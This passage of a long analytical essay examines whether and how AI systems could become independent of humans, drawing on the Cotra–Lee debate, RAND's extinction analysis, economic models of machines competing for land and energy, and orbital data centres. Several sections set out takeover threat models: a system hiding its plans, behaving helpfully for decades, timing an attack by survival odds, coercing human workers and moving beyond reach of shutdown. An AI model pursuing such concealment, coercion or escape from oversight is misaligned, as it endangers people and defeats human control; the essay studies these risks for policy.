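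Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on people for important physical tasks. In her view, they would not need to be self-sufficient until they killed the last person.

### Why Lee expects a much longer wait

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median forecast is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it will never happen. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate between Cotra and Lee, discusses why their forecasts differ. According to Cotra, Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. They mostly disagree about the physical work.

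Lee's doubts come from his reporting on robots. He visited Starship, a company whose wheeled robots deliver lunches along pavements, and wrote that such robots seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere, even though he thinks the hardware needed no major breakthrough. Waymo's self-driving taxis already work, but Lee expects the company to need years to build enough of them to replace most taxi drivers.

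Cotra estimates that manufacturers were already making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year at the time of the debate, though she concedes that the robots were not very useful. She suspects that their software limits them more than their bodies do. Lee thinks the bodies fall short as well, especially the hands. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking up an object without crushing it is harder because it takes exactly the right amount of force. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, recalled an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that engineers lack even the sensors to record what a human hand feels. Others reply that robots could use different sensors, just as self-driving cars use lasers and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes.

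Part of the disagreement is about when mass production of adequate robots could begin. Suppose factories make 10,000 adequate robots this year and double their output every year, and no robot wears out. The total passes 100 million in the fourteenth year and a billion in the seventeenth. Lee also allows 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to numbers like these, but he does not think a good prototype exists yet. Cotra thinks better software might make existing robots good enough.

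Lee's other concern is repair. A human body heals its own cuts and can work for decades, but a robot might go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out. If each repair takes two days of another robot's labour, that leaves five days of every seven for other work. If it takes seven, the robots can do nothing except repair one another. Lee thinks that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do most jobs, perhaps after the world's machines had been fitted with larger knobs. Skilful robots that keep breaking down would be much less useful to an AI system that had no human mechanics.

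### Skills nobody has written down

Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know details such as which settings prevent a fault in a particular machine. A system whose chips last six years would not survive that long unless it had saved enough spares.

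Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI systems to do this work by then, because automating it is profitable. She also expects the systems to be much better at learning a new job from textbooks and from their own mistakes. Lee is unsure how large the profits would be. He supposes that chip factories have already automated most routine tasks and keep people to fix the machines, so replacing those people might save wages without producing many more chips. Cotra replies that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects. She says automation would help companies build more factories, including in countries that lack trained workers.

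Neither of them had a figure for how much of the work in TSMC's factories people still do. Cotra would like someone to survey this, along with human labor in power production and the rest of the supply chain. The results would show how far the industry is from running without people, and repeating the survey would show how quickly it is automating.

The mines and suppliers further up the chain are a harder case for Cotra, because nobody has as strong an incentive to train an AI system for each of their jobs. She expects general-purpose robots to do this work. Models trained on a broad range of text learned to write code, hold a conversation and answer history questions at around the same time, and she expects physical skills to develop in a similar way.

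### How many people the machines would need

Self-sufficient AI systems would need no humans, but Cotra thinks weaker milestones may matter more for policy. She guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She asked Lee whether they might one day need only a thousand unskilled workers, who would wear cameras and earpieces so that an AI system could direct them, while robots did nearly everything else.

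Lee thinks an AI system could run a society in this way a decade or more before robots could replace everyone, if people put up with it. But he believes it would take far more than a thousand people, because someone has to be at the mine in Chile when a machine there needs help, and someone else has to crawl under a building to connect a cable. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of the work in many jobs with specialised robots and hire people for the rest, which would let production grow without making people unnecessary.

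Even so, automation on that scale would greatly reduce the number of people a hostile system would need. Suppose AI depends on 30 million workers and companies automate 99 per cent of what they do. If the industry also grows a hundredfold, it will still employ 30 million people, but a system that needed only today's output could manage with 300,000. Cotra points out that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough.

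Lee says rapid growth in the number of humanoid robots would show he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good. Cotra would extend her forecast for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next two or three years. She would also like to see graphs of humanoid robot production and of how fast robot hands are improving.

None of this evidence rules out a route to independence from humans that avoids robots. Cotra suggests that superintelligent systems might direct people and machines in a laboratory to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In her original post, she imagines that AI might eventually run inside machines like bacteria, which multiply within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Such a system would not need chip factories or human labor. Lee agrees that enough intelligent AI systems would probably find some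 alternative, but thinks it might take decades. He says engineers can build aircraft that outperform birds in some respects, but not one that can land on a branch and use as little energy as a bird. Cotra and Lee disagree about how quickly a superintelligence could invent radically new technology, which data on the number of robots will not resolve.

### What RAND says extinction would require

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, approached the question from the side of the attack. Its report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* came out in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to prove it wrong. The team did not ask whether an AI system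 would try to kill everyone, only whether it could succeed. It concluded that the system would fail unless it had all four of the following:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as chemical factories
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to carry on without people to maintain it

The last requirement matters even before extinction is complete. Vermeer calculates that a disease killing 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The system would have to find and kill the survivors after most of the people who ran the power stations had died. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report's judgement that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down"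 at that stage.

RAND's requirement that AI be able to operate without human maintainers is easier to meet than Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency. A system with stored chips and its own solar panels might meet RAND's requirement by lasting the few years it needed to hunt down survivors, but it would not be self-sufficient because it could never make another chip. Human extinction could therefore come before self-sufficient AI if the system's goals did not depend on its own survival afterwards.

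### Reasons to wait, and systems that might not

A system that cares about its future has good reason to wait. Suppose it can kill everyone now but thinks it has only a 30 per cent chance of surviving afterwards. In five years, with more robots, that chance would be 90 per cent. If each year carries a 5 per cent risk that people discover its plans and shut it down, it has a 77 per cent chance of lasting the five years. Waiting therefore gives it about a 70 per cent chance of surviving (0.77 × 0.9).

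The calculation changes if the system expects people to replace it soon. If it had only a one-in-five chance of lasting five years, it would have an 18 per cent chance of surviving by waiting, and would do better to attack at once. Its dependence on people would therefore do little to deter it.

According to *Extinction Attacks*, while a system waited it could bargain openly with people, pursue its goals secretly on a small scale, or behave so helpfully for decades that people handed it more and more of the economy. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* similarly describes hypothetical systems that mostly behave well as their numbers and power grow, and that recruit human allies with threats or promises. Good behaviour during this period would therefore be poor evidence that a system was safe.

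*Extinction Attacks* suggests keeping the supply chain reliant on human labour and connecting data centres to national grids instead of giving them their own power plants, so that waiting or bargaining is more attractive to an AI system than attack. Both measures would also make it harder for a system to become independent unnoticed. But Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate their own work because automation will be faster and cheaper, so they would have to give up money to keep this protection.

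Even if an AI system needed humans to survive, that dependence would protect people's lives better than their freedom, since the system could deny political power to the workers it needed. It also would not need everyone. If it could manage with 300,000 workers out of 8 billion people, its dependence would give it a reason to keep only about one person in 27,000 alive.

All of this assumes that the system plans ahead. A system without long-term goals has less reason to seize resources, as AI Impacts points out, but it could still do great damage while pursuing a short-term goal. If its task ends within days, the fact that its chips will wear out in six years would not deter it. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack gave up their own runs to help others, so the prospect of ending did not deter them either.

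One LessWrong reader worries most about a system that is strong enough to cause a disaster but too careless to foresee the consequences for itself. The reader compares this to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. In the reader's example, a system playing an evil AI seizes a large share of the world's computers, communications and power without thinking further. Later it needs maintenance and tries to call the engineers, but nobody answers, and the phones no longer work.

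## Machines and humans bidding for land and energy

Machines could also leave people short of land and energy without attacking anyone, if whoever controls the machines outbids everyone else. This version of the argument doesn't depend on a system seeking power or hiding its aims. Farmers and power companies would sell willingly, and each sale could benefit both sides. Whether other people could still afford food would depend on what they earned and owned once machines could do their work.

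### Machines as consumers

Economists usually treat people as agents who consume things and machines as objects that people own. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, a talk to fellow economists, Korinek (2018) treats both as agents that absorb resources to maintain, improve or multiply themselves and supply services in return. As he puts it in Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity". A machine doesn't have to be conscious to count as an agent, and Korinek includes corporations too.

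In his model, people and machines work with something that nobody can make more of, such as land, and share the output:

Xₕ + Xₘ = Y = F(AₕLₕ, AₘLₘ, T)

Y is total output, Xₕ is what people absorb and Xₘ is what machines absorb. Lₕ and Lₘ are the amounts of human and machine labour, Aₕ and Aₘ are their productivity, and T is the fixed supply of land or energy.

Suppose a machine needs 2 units of output a year for upkeep. If it adds 3 units to production, 1 unit is left over for people. If it adds only 1, people have to give up a unit to keep it running. Korinek accordingly finds that unproductive machines compete with people, while more productive ones benefit them. But with a fixed amount of land, each additional machine tends to add less than the one before, so machines that benefit people when there are a million of them could compete with people when there are a billion.

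How the output is divided depends on who controls the resources. Under existing property rights, machines could gain a larger share by being more productive or more patient than people. They could also gain it outside the market, through superior intelligence or force. Korinek concludes that an economy with no human workers or consumers is possible. In such an economy, mines could sell metal to chip factories, which could sell chips to the companies that run the mines. It would need the same mines, factories and robots as Cotra's self-sufficient AI.

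In a later talk, *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (2019), Korinek estimated how far this had gone in the United States. In 2018, people absorbed 68 per cent of spending through consumption and machines 18 per cent through investment, with government spending shared between them. He thinks the 18 per cent greatly understates the machines' share, because companies record much of what they spend on machines as a running cost. But the figure doesn't show that machines were taking resources at people's expense, because investment also includes new houses, and companies buy most machines to sell things to people.

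### What trade guarantees

A common reply is that people will always have something to sell. According to the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* illustrates this with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Time for 10 hot dogs | Time for 15 buns | Total time without trade | Total time with trade |
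|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours | 25 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 45 hours |

With trade, Freedonia bakes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Both countries save time, even though Freedonia is faster at making both goods. In the time it takes each country to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania 1.5, so both gain at any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog.

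If machines worked in Freedonia and people in Sylvania, the people would still have jobs, but their wages would be capped. Even if Freedonia became a hundred times faster at making both goods, it could still make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make one hot dog, so it would never trade more than 2.25 buns for a hot dog. A Sylvanian makes one hot dog an hour and so could earn at most 22.5 buns in ten hours.

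A Sylvanian who owns a field can refuse the trade and live as before, but one who rents cannot count on this. Suppose a person needs 15 buns a day to survive. If Freedonia's machines can use the land so profitably that the rent rises to 10 buns a day, the renter has at most 12.5 left, which is too few to live on, even though trading still leaves them better off than not trading.

Korinek makes this point in an interview, AEI's *5 quick questions for economist Anton Korinek on AI*. The theory predicts that both sides can gain from an exchange, he says, but not that the terms will be good enough to live on. Korinek and Juelfs (2023), in *Preparing for the Non-Existent Future of Work*, write the danger as

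F_ℓ(ℓ, m) < c₀

The left side is what one more unit of human labour adds to output when the economy already has ℓ units of labour and m of other inputs. In a competitive market, this is the wage. The right side is the cost of keeping a worker alive. In a more extreme case, machines could replace any amount of human labour for less than it costs to feed and house the workers.

The example also assumes that Freedonia respects Sylvania's property. Trade saves Freedonia only one hour in 26. If seizing Sylvania's land would save two hours, after accounting for the effort of fighting, Freedonia would do better to seize it. Yudkowsky compares this to the European conquest of the Americas, where the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more to the newcomers than the inhabitants' land.

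### Scarce chips and plentiful jobs

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) accepts that AI may become better than people at every task. He argues that most people could still have well-paid work because AI needs computing capacity, which is limited, and human labour does not.

Suppose a unit of computing capacity could provide a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth only $200. Using the computer for medicine would mean giving up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so it makes sense to leave the appointment to the human doctor. Smith adds that if AI made society very rich, patients might pay the doctor far more than they do today.

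The doctor's income in this example depends on computing capacity staying expensive. At $2,000 a unit, no patient would pay for the machine, and the doctor could charge up to $200. If the price fell to $900, a patient could gain $100 by choosing the machine, so the doctor could charge no more than $100, and at $800 the doctor could not charge anything.

Smith answers this kind of objection by arguing that more AI makes society richer, which raises demand for AI and so the value of its best uses. But demand and supply can both grow while the price falls. Spending on computers has grown enormously over the past few decades even though a given amount of computation has become far cheaper. Smith's conclusion holds only if demand grows faster than supply, which comparative advantage does not guarantee.

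Rising wages would not be a reliable sign of safety either. Smith describes an economic model in which human labour remains a valuable complement to machines until machines take over the last task. Human labour then suddenly becomes a poor substitute for machines, and wages fall sharply, though not to zero.

### Horses and hay

Korinek and Smith both discuss horses, which lost most of their work to tractors and motor vehicles. Korinek quotes the economist Wassily Leontief, who predicted in 1983 that human labour would lose its importance in the same way. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things, but their number in the United States fell steeply.

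According to Smith, the main problem with horses was that they took up city land for stables and human time for their care, both of which had become more profitable to use in other ways. Food mattered less because calories were getting cheaper. Yudkowsky argues that the arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes that everyone's labour continues to exist, but a horse's hay is not always worth paying for. He was answering people who expect superintelligences to leave Earth alone and trade with it, but his point also applies to Smith's doctor, who needs food too.

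Smith accepts this limit. Only AI is constrained by computing capacity, but people and machines both need energy. He writes that if more energy were all it took to make more computing capacity, it could become profitable to starve people to run more AI. He doubts that energy will be the main limit, because chip factories are hard to build. He cites Rock's Law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years.

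Smith emphasised the danger more when he republished the essay in 2026. He now presents it as a case for laws that stop data centres from taking too much of the energy and land people need. Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* quotes him suggesting space development as another way to reduce the competition.

Unlike horses, people own land and can vote. People who own a share of the machines can live on the profits after wages fall, but those with only labour to sell are much closer to the horse's position and depend on what owners and governments decide to provide.

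### What a hectare could earn

A one-hectare field illustrates how the bidding would work. It receives about 10 million kilowatt-hours of sunlight a year, at the rate Benson-Tilsen and Soares give. If solar panels converted a tenth of this into electricity for computers, allowing for their efficiency and the gaps between them, the field would supply about 1 million kilowatt-hours a year.

Suppose also that the field earns $500 a year from crops after costs. Let m be the amount left from each kilowatt-hour after paying for the panels and their upkeep. Electricity is the more profitable use if

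1,000,000 × m > $500

so m only has to exceed a twentieth of a cent. At one cent, the hectare would earn $10,000 a year, 20 times what it earned from crops.

Food prices would rise as farmland shrank, which would help farmers compete. If the hectare fed ten people, a farmer could match the $10,000 only if each of them paid $950 more a year for food. Many people in rich countries could afford this, but it is more than a year's income for someone living on two dollars a day.

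The owner of the field can't charge such a rent while plenty of desert or roof space is available nearby. If using the desert would cost a company an extra $300 per hectare each year, the company would pay only $300 more in rent for the field than for the desert. Farmland becomes expensive only when machines have used up most of the cheaper sites, or when the cheaper sites are too far from where the electricity is needed. How soon that happens depends mainly on how fast machines multiply.

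### An industrial explosion

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will set off a period of very rapid growth in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots. AGI is AI that can do the cognitive work people do. Binder expects it to become much cheaper than human workers within about a year, even if it costs the same at first.

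He then turns to input-output data, which record what each industry uses from the others. These data can help estimate how quickly a set of industries could reproduce its own equipment if human labour were not a constraint. According to the summary in AI Frontiers' *Damon Binder*, a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year without further breakthroughs.

Human consumption matters to this result because it slows the growth of the machine stock. Suppose each dollar's worth of machines produces $1.10 of goods a year, and a tenth of the machines wear out annually. If all the output goes into new machines, the stock doubles in a year. If people consume 68 per cent of the output, which was consumption's share of American spending in 2018, about 35 cents per dollar of machines is left to invest. Ten cents of that replaces worn-out machines, so the stock grows by about a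 quarter a year and takes about three years to double.

After ten years, the economy that gave people nothing would have about a hundred times as many machines as the other. The patience in Korinek's model could matter in this way, because owners or AI systems that reinvested nearly everything could soon outbid those who spent their income on food and houses.

Growth at this speed would also make land scarce sooner. If solar farms for machines covered a thousandth of the world's farmland and their area doubled every year, they would cover all of it in ten years. Machines could also build chip factories, which would weaken the limit that Smith relies on. Heat from so much industry could also become a problem.

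In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* (Moorhouse 2026), the research organisation Forethought interviewed Binder about his argument. A post sharing the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum objects that Binder's analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Input-output data come from industries as people run them today, so they can't show whether robots would break down as often as Lee fears, or whether landowners and governments would let the factories spread. Annual doubling is better understood as what the equipment might allow than as a forecast.

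### Owners, taxes and laws

If people own the machines, they receive the profits and can use the money to buy food. Smith's essay assumes human ownership, though he also worries that AI systems could demand to own their means of production. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why human ownership might not be enough to keep people in control.

They first observe that the economy serves people partly because it depends on them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output, and wages have taken around 60 per cent for more than a century. People can also strike, boycott a company or change employers. If AI replaced their labour, most would lose their wages and this leverage. Companies that kept people in charge of every decision would fall behind those that did not.

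Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live well on profits or state payments, but machines make most of the decisions and take a growing share of resources. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people can no longer afford necessities even though the economy is booming. Entertainment might still be almost free, because it takes little land.

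Owning capital might only delay the second outcome. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example gives less reason to worry about access to food than about political control. Aristocrats who kept their land could still eat, and land would become valuable if machines needed it. People who owned neither land nor machines would be most at risk.

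A government could tax the landowners to support the people facing higher food prices. *Korinek & Stiglitz — AI, Innovator Rents and Non-Distortionary Redistribution*, a summary of work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, explains why this tax would do little economic harm. If growth is limited by something in fixed supply, its owners collect the gains, and taxing them does not reduce the supply. In the field example, rent rises by $9,500. Taxing away the whole increase would raise enough to give each of the ten people $950, exactly covering the higher price of their food. Korinek also suggests setting aside some property for humans, which would protect them even if they could not win an auction.

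A government might not choose to redistribute income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution shifts the burden from the economy to the state. Governments have historically needed citizens to pay taxes, work and serve as soldiers, which gave them a reason to share power. A state funded by taxes from AI would have less reason to do so, and its citizens would depend on it for their income. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue. The comparison is imperfect, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, but democracy is easier to keep in a country that still needs its citizens' labour.

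International competition makes the problem harder. A country that slowed its machines to protect its citizens might become poorer and weaker than one that did not. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

In *Why do we need social singularity*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. He points out that the feedback in them always makes the risk worse, whereas people usually react to a new technology and change its course. He expects conflict over AI to start early, because people act on what they believe is coming, just as customers can ruin a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money. Smith likewise thinks most governments would step in before AI priced people out of food.

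Jedlička's objection is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would go smoothly, but it does not establish that the resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that strikes and uprisings would lose much of their force once machines did the work and staffed the police, so resistance would have the best chance while employers and governments still needed people. Bidding for land and energy might not become severe until people had lost much of that leverage.

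### Today's disputes over data centres

People are already arguing about how much electricity and land data centres should have. Smith notes that the American senator Bernie Sanders wants a hard cap on data centres, but Smith would prefer something less strict. Such disputes are weak evidence about the long run, because a local shortage may exist only because power stations and transmission lines take years to build. Korinek's argument is about resources that stay scarce even after everyone has had time to build.

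The amount of land needed is also still small. At the yield assumed above, a data centre that draws one gigawatt all year would need about 8,700 hectares of solar panels, a square a little over nine kilometres per side. Its neighbours might have good reason to object, but food production would hardly change.

The companies bidding for the electricity also belong to people and mostly sell services to people. Such competition can still be deadly. Smith notes that growing crops for sale is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions of people in India in the late nineteenth century, because the market sent resources to distant buyers who could pay more than the victims. The famine is evidence that property rights and willing buyers don't guarantee that everyone has enough to eat, though the winning bidders were human.

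Evidence about machines as consumers would have to come from national accounts. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of output separately from labour and capital, and tracking how much AI systems spend without supervision. Comparing farmland rents with the incomes of people who own no land would also help. If rents rose much faster than those incomes for years, even in places with new power stations and plenty of empty desert, that would be far stronger evidence of the competition Korinek describes than a dispute over one data centre.

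## Machines that need no air, water or mild climate

Competition for land would ease if machines moved to places where people can't live. Computers don't need air, and open space might suit them better than a river valley. Some writers conclude that people and machines could live apart in peace. Others conclude the opposite, because a machine that doesn't need breathable air loses nothing by ruining it.

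### The case for living apart

In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from his 2026 book, Gregory Stock argues that AI would have no reason to fight people over the Earth. He says people thrive in a thin, wet film on the planet's surface, while AI "does best in a cold vacuum" and would prefer space, which has far more room. People's needs are also small next to the energy available to an advanced civilisation. Stock concedes that Earth would still attract machines for the materials that people dig up for them. But he adds that many people already spend their working lives building chips and power stations for AI, and that it would hardly want to lose servants who need so little.

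In *The Limits to AIs*, an essay written with the AI model Claude, Ugo Bardi reaches a similar conclusion from ecology. In 1934 the biologist Georgii Gause put two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, into a flask with the same food, and one died out. This illustrates competitive exclusion, the principle that two species can't coexist indefinitely if the same resource limits both. Bardi expects people and AI to compete for sunlit land, which people use for crops and machines would use for solar panels. In the extreme case, panels would cover the whole planet and nothing biological would survive. This could happen if the designs that work best kept multiplying, even if the machines were not hostile and wanted nothing.

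Species can coexist if they live in different places. Trees shade out grass in a valley, but high on a mountain it is too cold for trees and the grass survives. Bardi proposes a similar boundary between people and AI. Solar panels perform poorly in wet tropical forests, in monsoon belts and beyond about 60 degrees latitude, and he estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of ice-free land is bad for panels but decent for people. Panels do better in deserts, where few people live, and best in space. Because the minerals for panels and chips are limited, he expects machines to use them where sunlight is strongest.

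The comparison with trees is imperfect because cold stops a tree from growing, while a solar panel in a cloudy country just produces less electricity. Bardi's treeline therefore depends on minerals staying scarce, so that each panel on a farm means one fewer in orbit. But scarcity would also give machines a stronger reason to dig up any land that contains ore, including farmland, at least until they could mine the Moon or the asteroids.

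Even in his peaceful future, Bardi expects machines to mine whatever minerals are left on Earth and perhaps to keep some sunny regions. People would live in smaller numbers, with simpler technology, and recycle the ruins of their former cities. They would survive but lose much of their control over the future.

In *My thoughts on AI safety*, Noah Smith (2025) writes that he isn't very afraid that superintelligent AI will destroy humanity, but he suggests ways to reduce the risk. In a passage that Marginal Revolution quotes, he proposes that people encourage separation between AI and people by speeding up the development of space, which is much less hostile to robots and computers than to humans.

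He would also let a fairly capable AI rewrite its own goals, so that it could be content without endless land and energy. But if Bostrom is right that agents protect their goals, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips would have no reason to change that goal.

### How cheap space would have to be

Smith's proposal could hold down the price of farmland, as nearby desert does, because a company would pay no more for a field than it saved by not going to orbit. The one-hectare field in the discussion of land prices earns $500 a year from crops. The company's saving would be less than that only if orbit cost less than 0.05 cents more per kilowatt-hour than the field.

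Cheaper launches would therefore limit how high land prices could rise, but they would do little to protect food production until operating in orbit cost almost as little as using farmland. The limit applies only if machines or their owners pay for land. A system that could seize farmland would instead weigh moving to orbit against fighting for the land.

### Losing heat in a vacuum

Space does offer a great deal of energy. According to Bardi, a solar panel in space near Earth constantly receives 1,360 watts of sunlight per square metre, while the best sites on the ground average about 200. If panels convert a fifth of the light into electricity, generating a gigawatt takes about 3.7 square kilometres of panels in orbit and 25 in a desert.

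Stock's cold vacuum is less helpful than it sounds, however. On the ground, air or water carries heat away from a computer. A vacuum contains neither, so the computer has to radiate its heat away, as Bardi acknowledges. A flat radiator that faces empty space on both sides loses heat at the rate

P = 2εσT⁴A

P is the power in watts, A is the area of the radiator and T is its temperature in kelvins. The emissivity ε measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator, and σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 300 kelvins (27 °C) and an emissivity of 0.9, each square metre of radiator loses about 827 watts. A gigawatt therefore needs

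A = 1,000,000,000 / 827 ≈ 1.2 million square metres,

or 1.2 square kilometres. This ignores the sunlight that the radiator absorbs, which would increase the area. Running the radiator hotter reduces it, because the heat loss depends on the fourth power of temperature. At 77 °C, 0.65 square kilometres would be enough.

Cooling in orbit is expensive but possible. Radiators at 27 °C would cover about a third as much area as the solar panels.

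### A million satellites

On 25 November 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites in the United States, gave SpaceX permission to launch up to a million orbital data centres. SpaceX's January application, quoted in CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*, calls the plan a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use all the energy of its star. In its stock market listing documents, SpaceX said it expected to start deploying the satellites as early as 2028.

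The licence allows more time. *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the first satellite must be in orbit by November 2033 and the full constellation by November 2040.

New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* describes satellites 70 to 75 metres across that would orbit 500 to about 1,000 kilometres up, each with solar panels generating as much as 250 kilowatts. Liquid would carry heat from the chips to 110 square metres of double-sided radiators. At 27 °C, the radiators would shed only about 91 kilowatts. They would need to run at about 113 °C to shed all 250, so SpaceX must be planning either hotter radiators or an average load well below the peak.

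A million of these satellites would generate 250 gigawatts at peak, a little over 1 per cent of the energy the world uses today. They would still depend on Earth, where factories would make the chips, rockets would launch the satellites, and SpaceX's Starlink network would deliver their results. If each satellite lasted six years, like the chips in the earlier example, SpaceX would have to launch about 167,000 a year, or 460 a day, to keep a million running. Nobody has published a plan to end this dependence by making chips in orbit.

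The satellites would also affect conditions on the ground. SpacePolicyOnline's *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reports that the Secure World Foundation and the American Astronomical Society have raised concerns about collisions, interference with astronomy and the atmospheric effects of satellites burning up on re-entry. Re-entries would be routine if hundreds of satellites wore out every day.

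SpaceX's plan gives Smith's idea some support, because disputes over land and electricity are part of orbit's appeal. New Atlas presents the satellites as a way around land-use permits, local opposition and shortages of power and water. But CBS News reports that thousands of data centres are still under construction on the ground, even though American voters approved dozens of proposals to restrict them in the 2026 midterm elections.

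Moving computers to orbit may also make them harder to control. One proposal for discouraging an AI attack was to connect data centres to national grids, so that the machines could not easily run without people. A satellite generates its own power, and nobody can easily reach it to unplug it. People can still cut it off as long as it needs replacement parts and a link to the ground, but a machine industry that could repair itself in space would need neither.

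### Why machines might use both

Machines will start on Earth, where the mines and factories are. People have long known that asteroids contain enormous amounts of metal, but they still mine in Australia because it costs less. To leave Earth, a machine would first need rockets, fuel and panels, and the nearest materials for these are on Earth. Bardi points out that lifting minerals out of Earth's gravity takes a lot of energy, which would favour the Moon and asteroids later on. By then the machines might already have done great damage.

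A machine could also use resources both in space and on Earth, like the agent that mined both the asteroid and the island. Sunlight on Earth still has value even though sunlight is abundant in space, so the question is how much the machine would lose by leaving Earth alone. The mineral scarcity Bardi describes could force a machine to choose between space and Earth, but only until machines found other sources.

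*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's view that the most likely result of rushing to build smarter-than-human AI is that it consumes the Earth for resources. In an interview on the podcast The Great Simplification, Soares said that most goals are easier to achieve in a transformed world, and that people would not survive most transformations because they can live only within a narrow range of conditions. This argument has little to do with how much energy Earth contains.

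By his argument, a rival with different needs could be more dangerous than one with the same needs. An army that conquers a valley to farm it may kill or expel the inhabitants, but it has a reason to keep the soil fertile and the water clean. A machine that would use the valley for chip factories has no such reason, and might poison the river to save a small amount on filters.

Bardi suggests that AI might stabilise the climate to preserve the biosphere, because living cells may make some organic compounds more efficiently than machines can and biological brains use little energy. But sealed greenhouses and laboratories could supply the compounds and the brains without a habitable planet.

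Stock describes machines as having little need for the conditions that keep people alive. He imagines how AI might kill people, though he doesn't expect it to want them dead. In his scenario, AI spends a century helping people until they rely on it for everything, then switches itself off without warning. Electricity, transport and water supplies fail, and 95 per cent of people die within months. Later the machines restart and hunt down the survivors.

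The scenario assumes that power stations and robots would still work after years without maintenance, which is doubtful because so many of their parts break. But a computer can sit switched off in a dry room for a year, far longer than the few days a person can survive without water.

### When waste heat becomes a problem

Machines could make Earth uncomfortably hot without releasing any poison, since nearly all the energy they use ends up as heat. Comparing that heat with the sunlight Earth absorbs gives an estimate of how much would matter. Sunlight in space delivers 1,360 watts per square metre, which averages out to 340 over the whole planet because a sphere has four times the area of a disc of the same width. Earth reflects about 30 per cent of this and absorbs about 238 watts per square metre, or roughly 121,000 terawatts in total.

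The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. One per cent of absorbed sunlight is about 1,210 terawatts, or 60 times as much. If energy use grew by 30 per cent a year, it would reach that level after

ln 60 / ln 1.3 ≈ 16 years.

The time needed depends heavily on the growth rate. At 2 per cent a year, which is closer to the recent rate, it would take about two centuries. With the annual doubling that Binder thinks an automated economy could achieve, it would take six years. If only the machines' share grew, starting from a tenth of a terawatt and rising by 30 per cent a year, it would take 36 years.

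The extra heat would be about 2.4 watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has an effect of nearly 4 watts per square metre, and climate scientists' usual central estimate is that this would eventually warm the planet by about 3 °C. At the same ratio, 2.4 watts per square metre would eventually warm it by about 1.8 °C, on top of any warming from greenhouse gases. Another ten years of 30 per cent growth would raise the heat to nearly 14 per cent of absorbed sunlight. That would warm the planet by more than 8 °C, even before feedbacks such as melting ice added to the warming.

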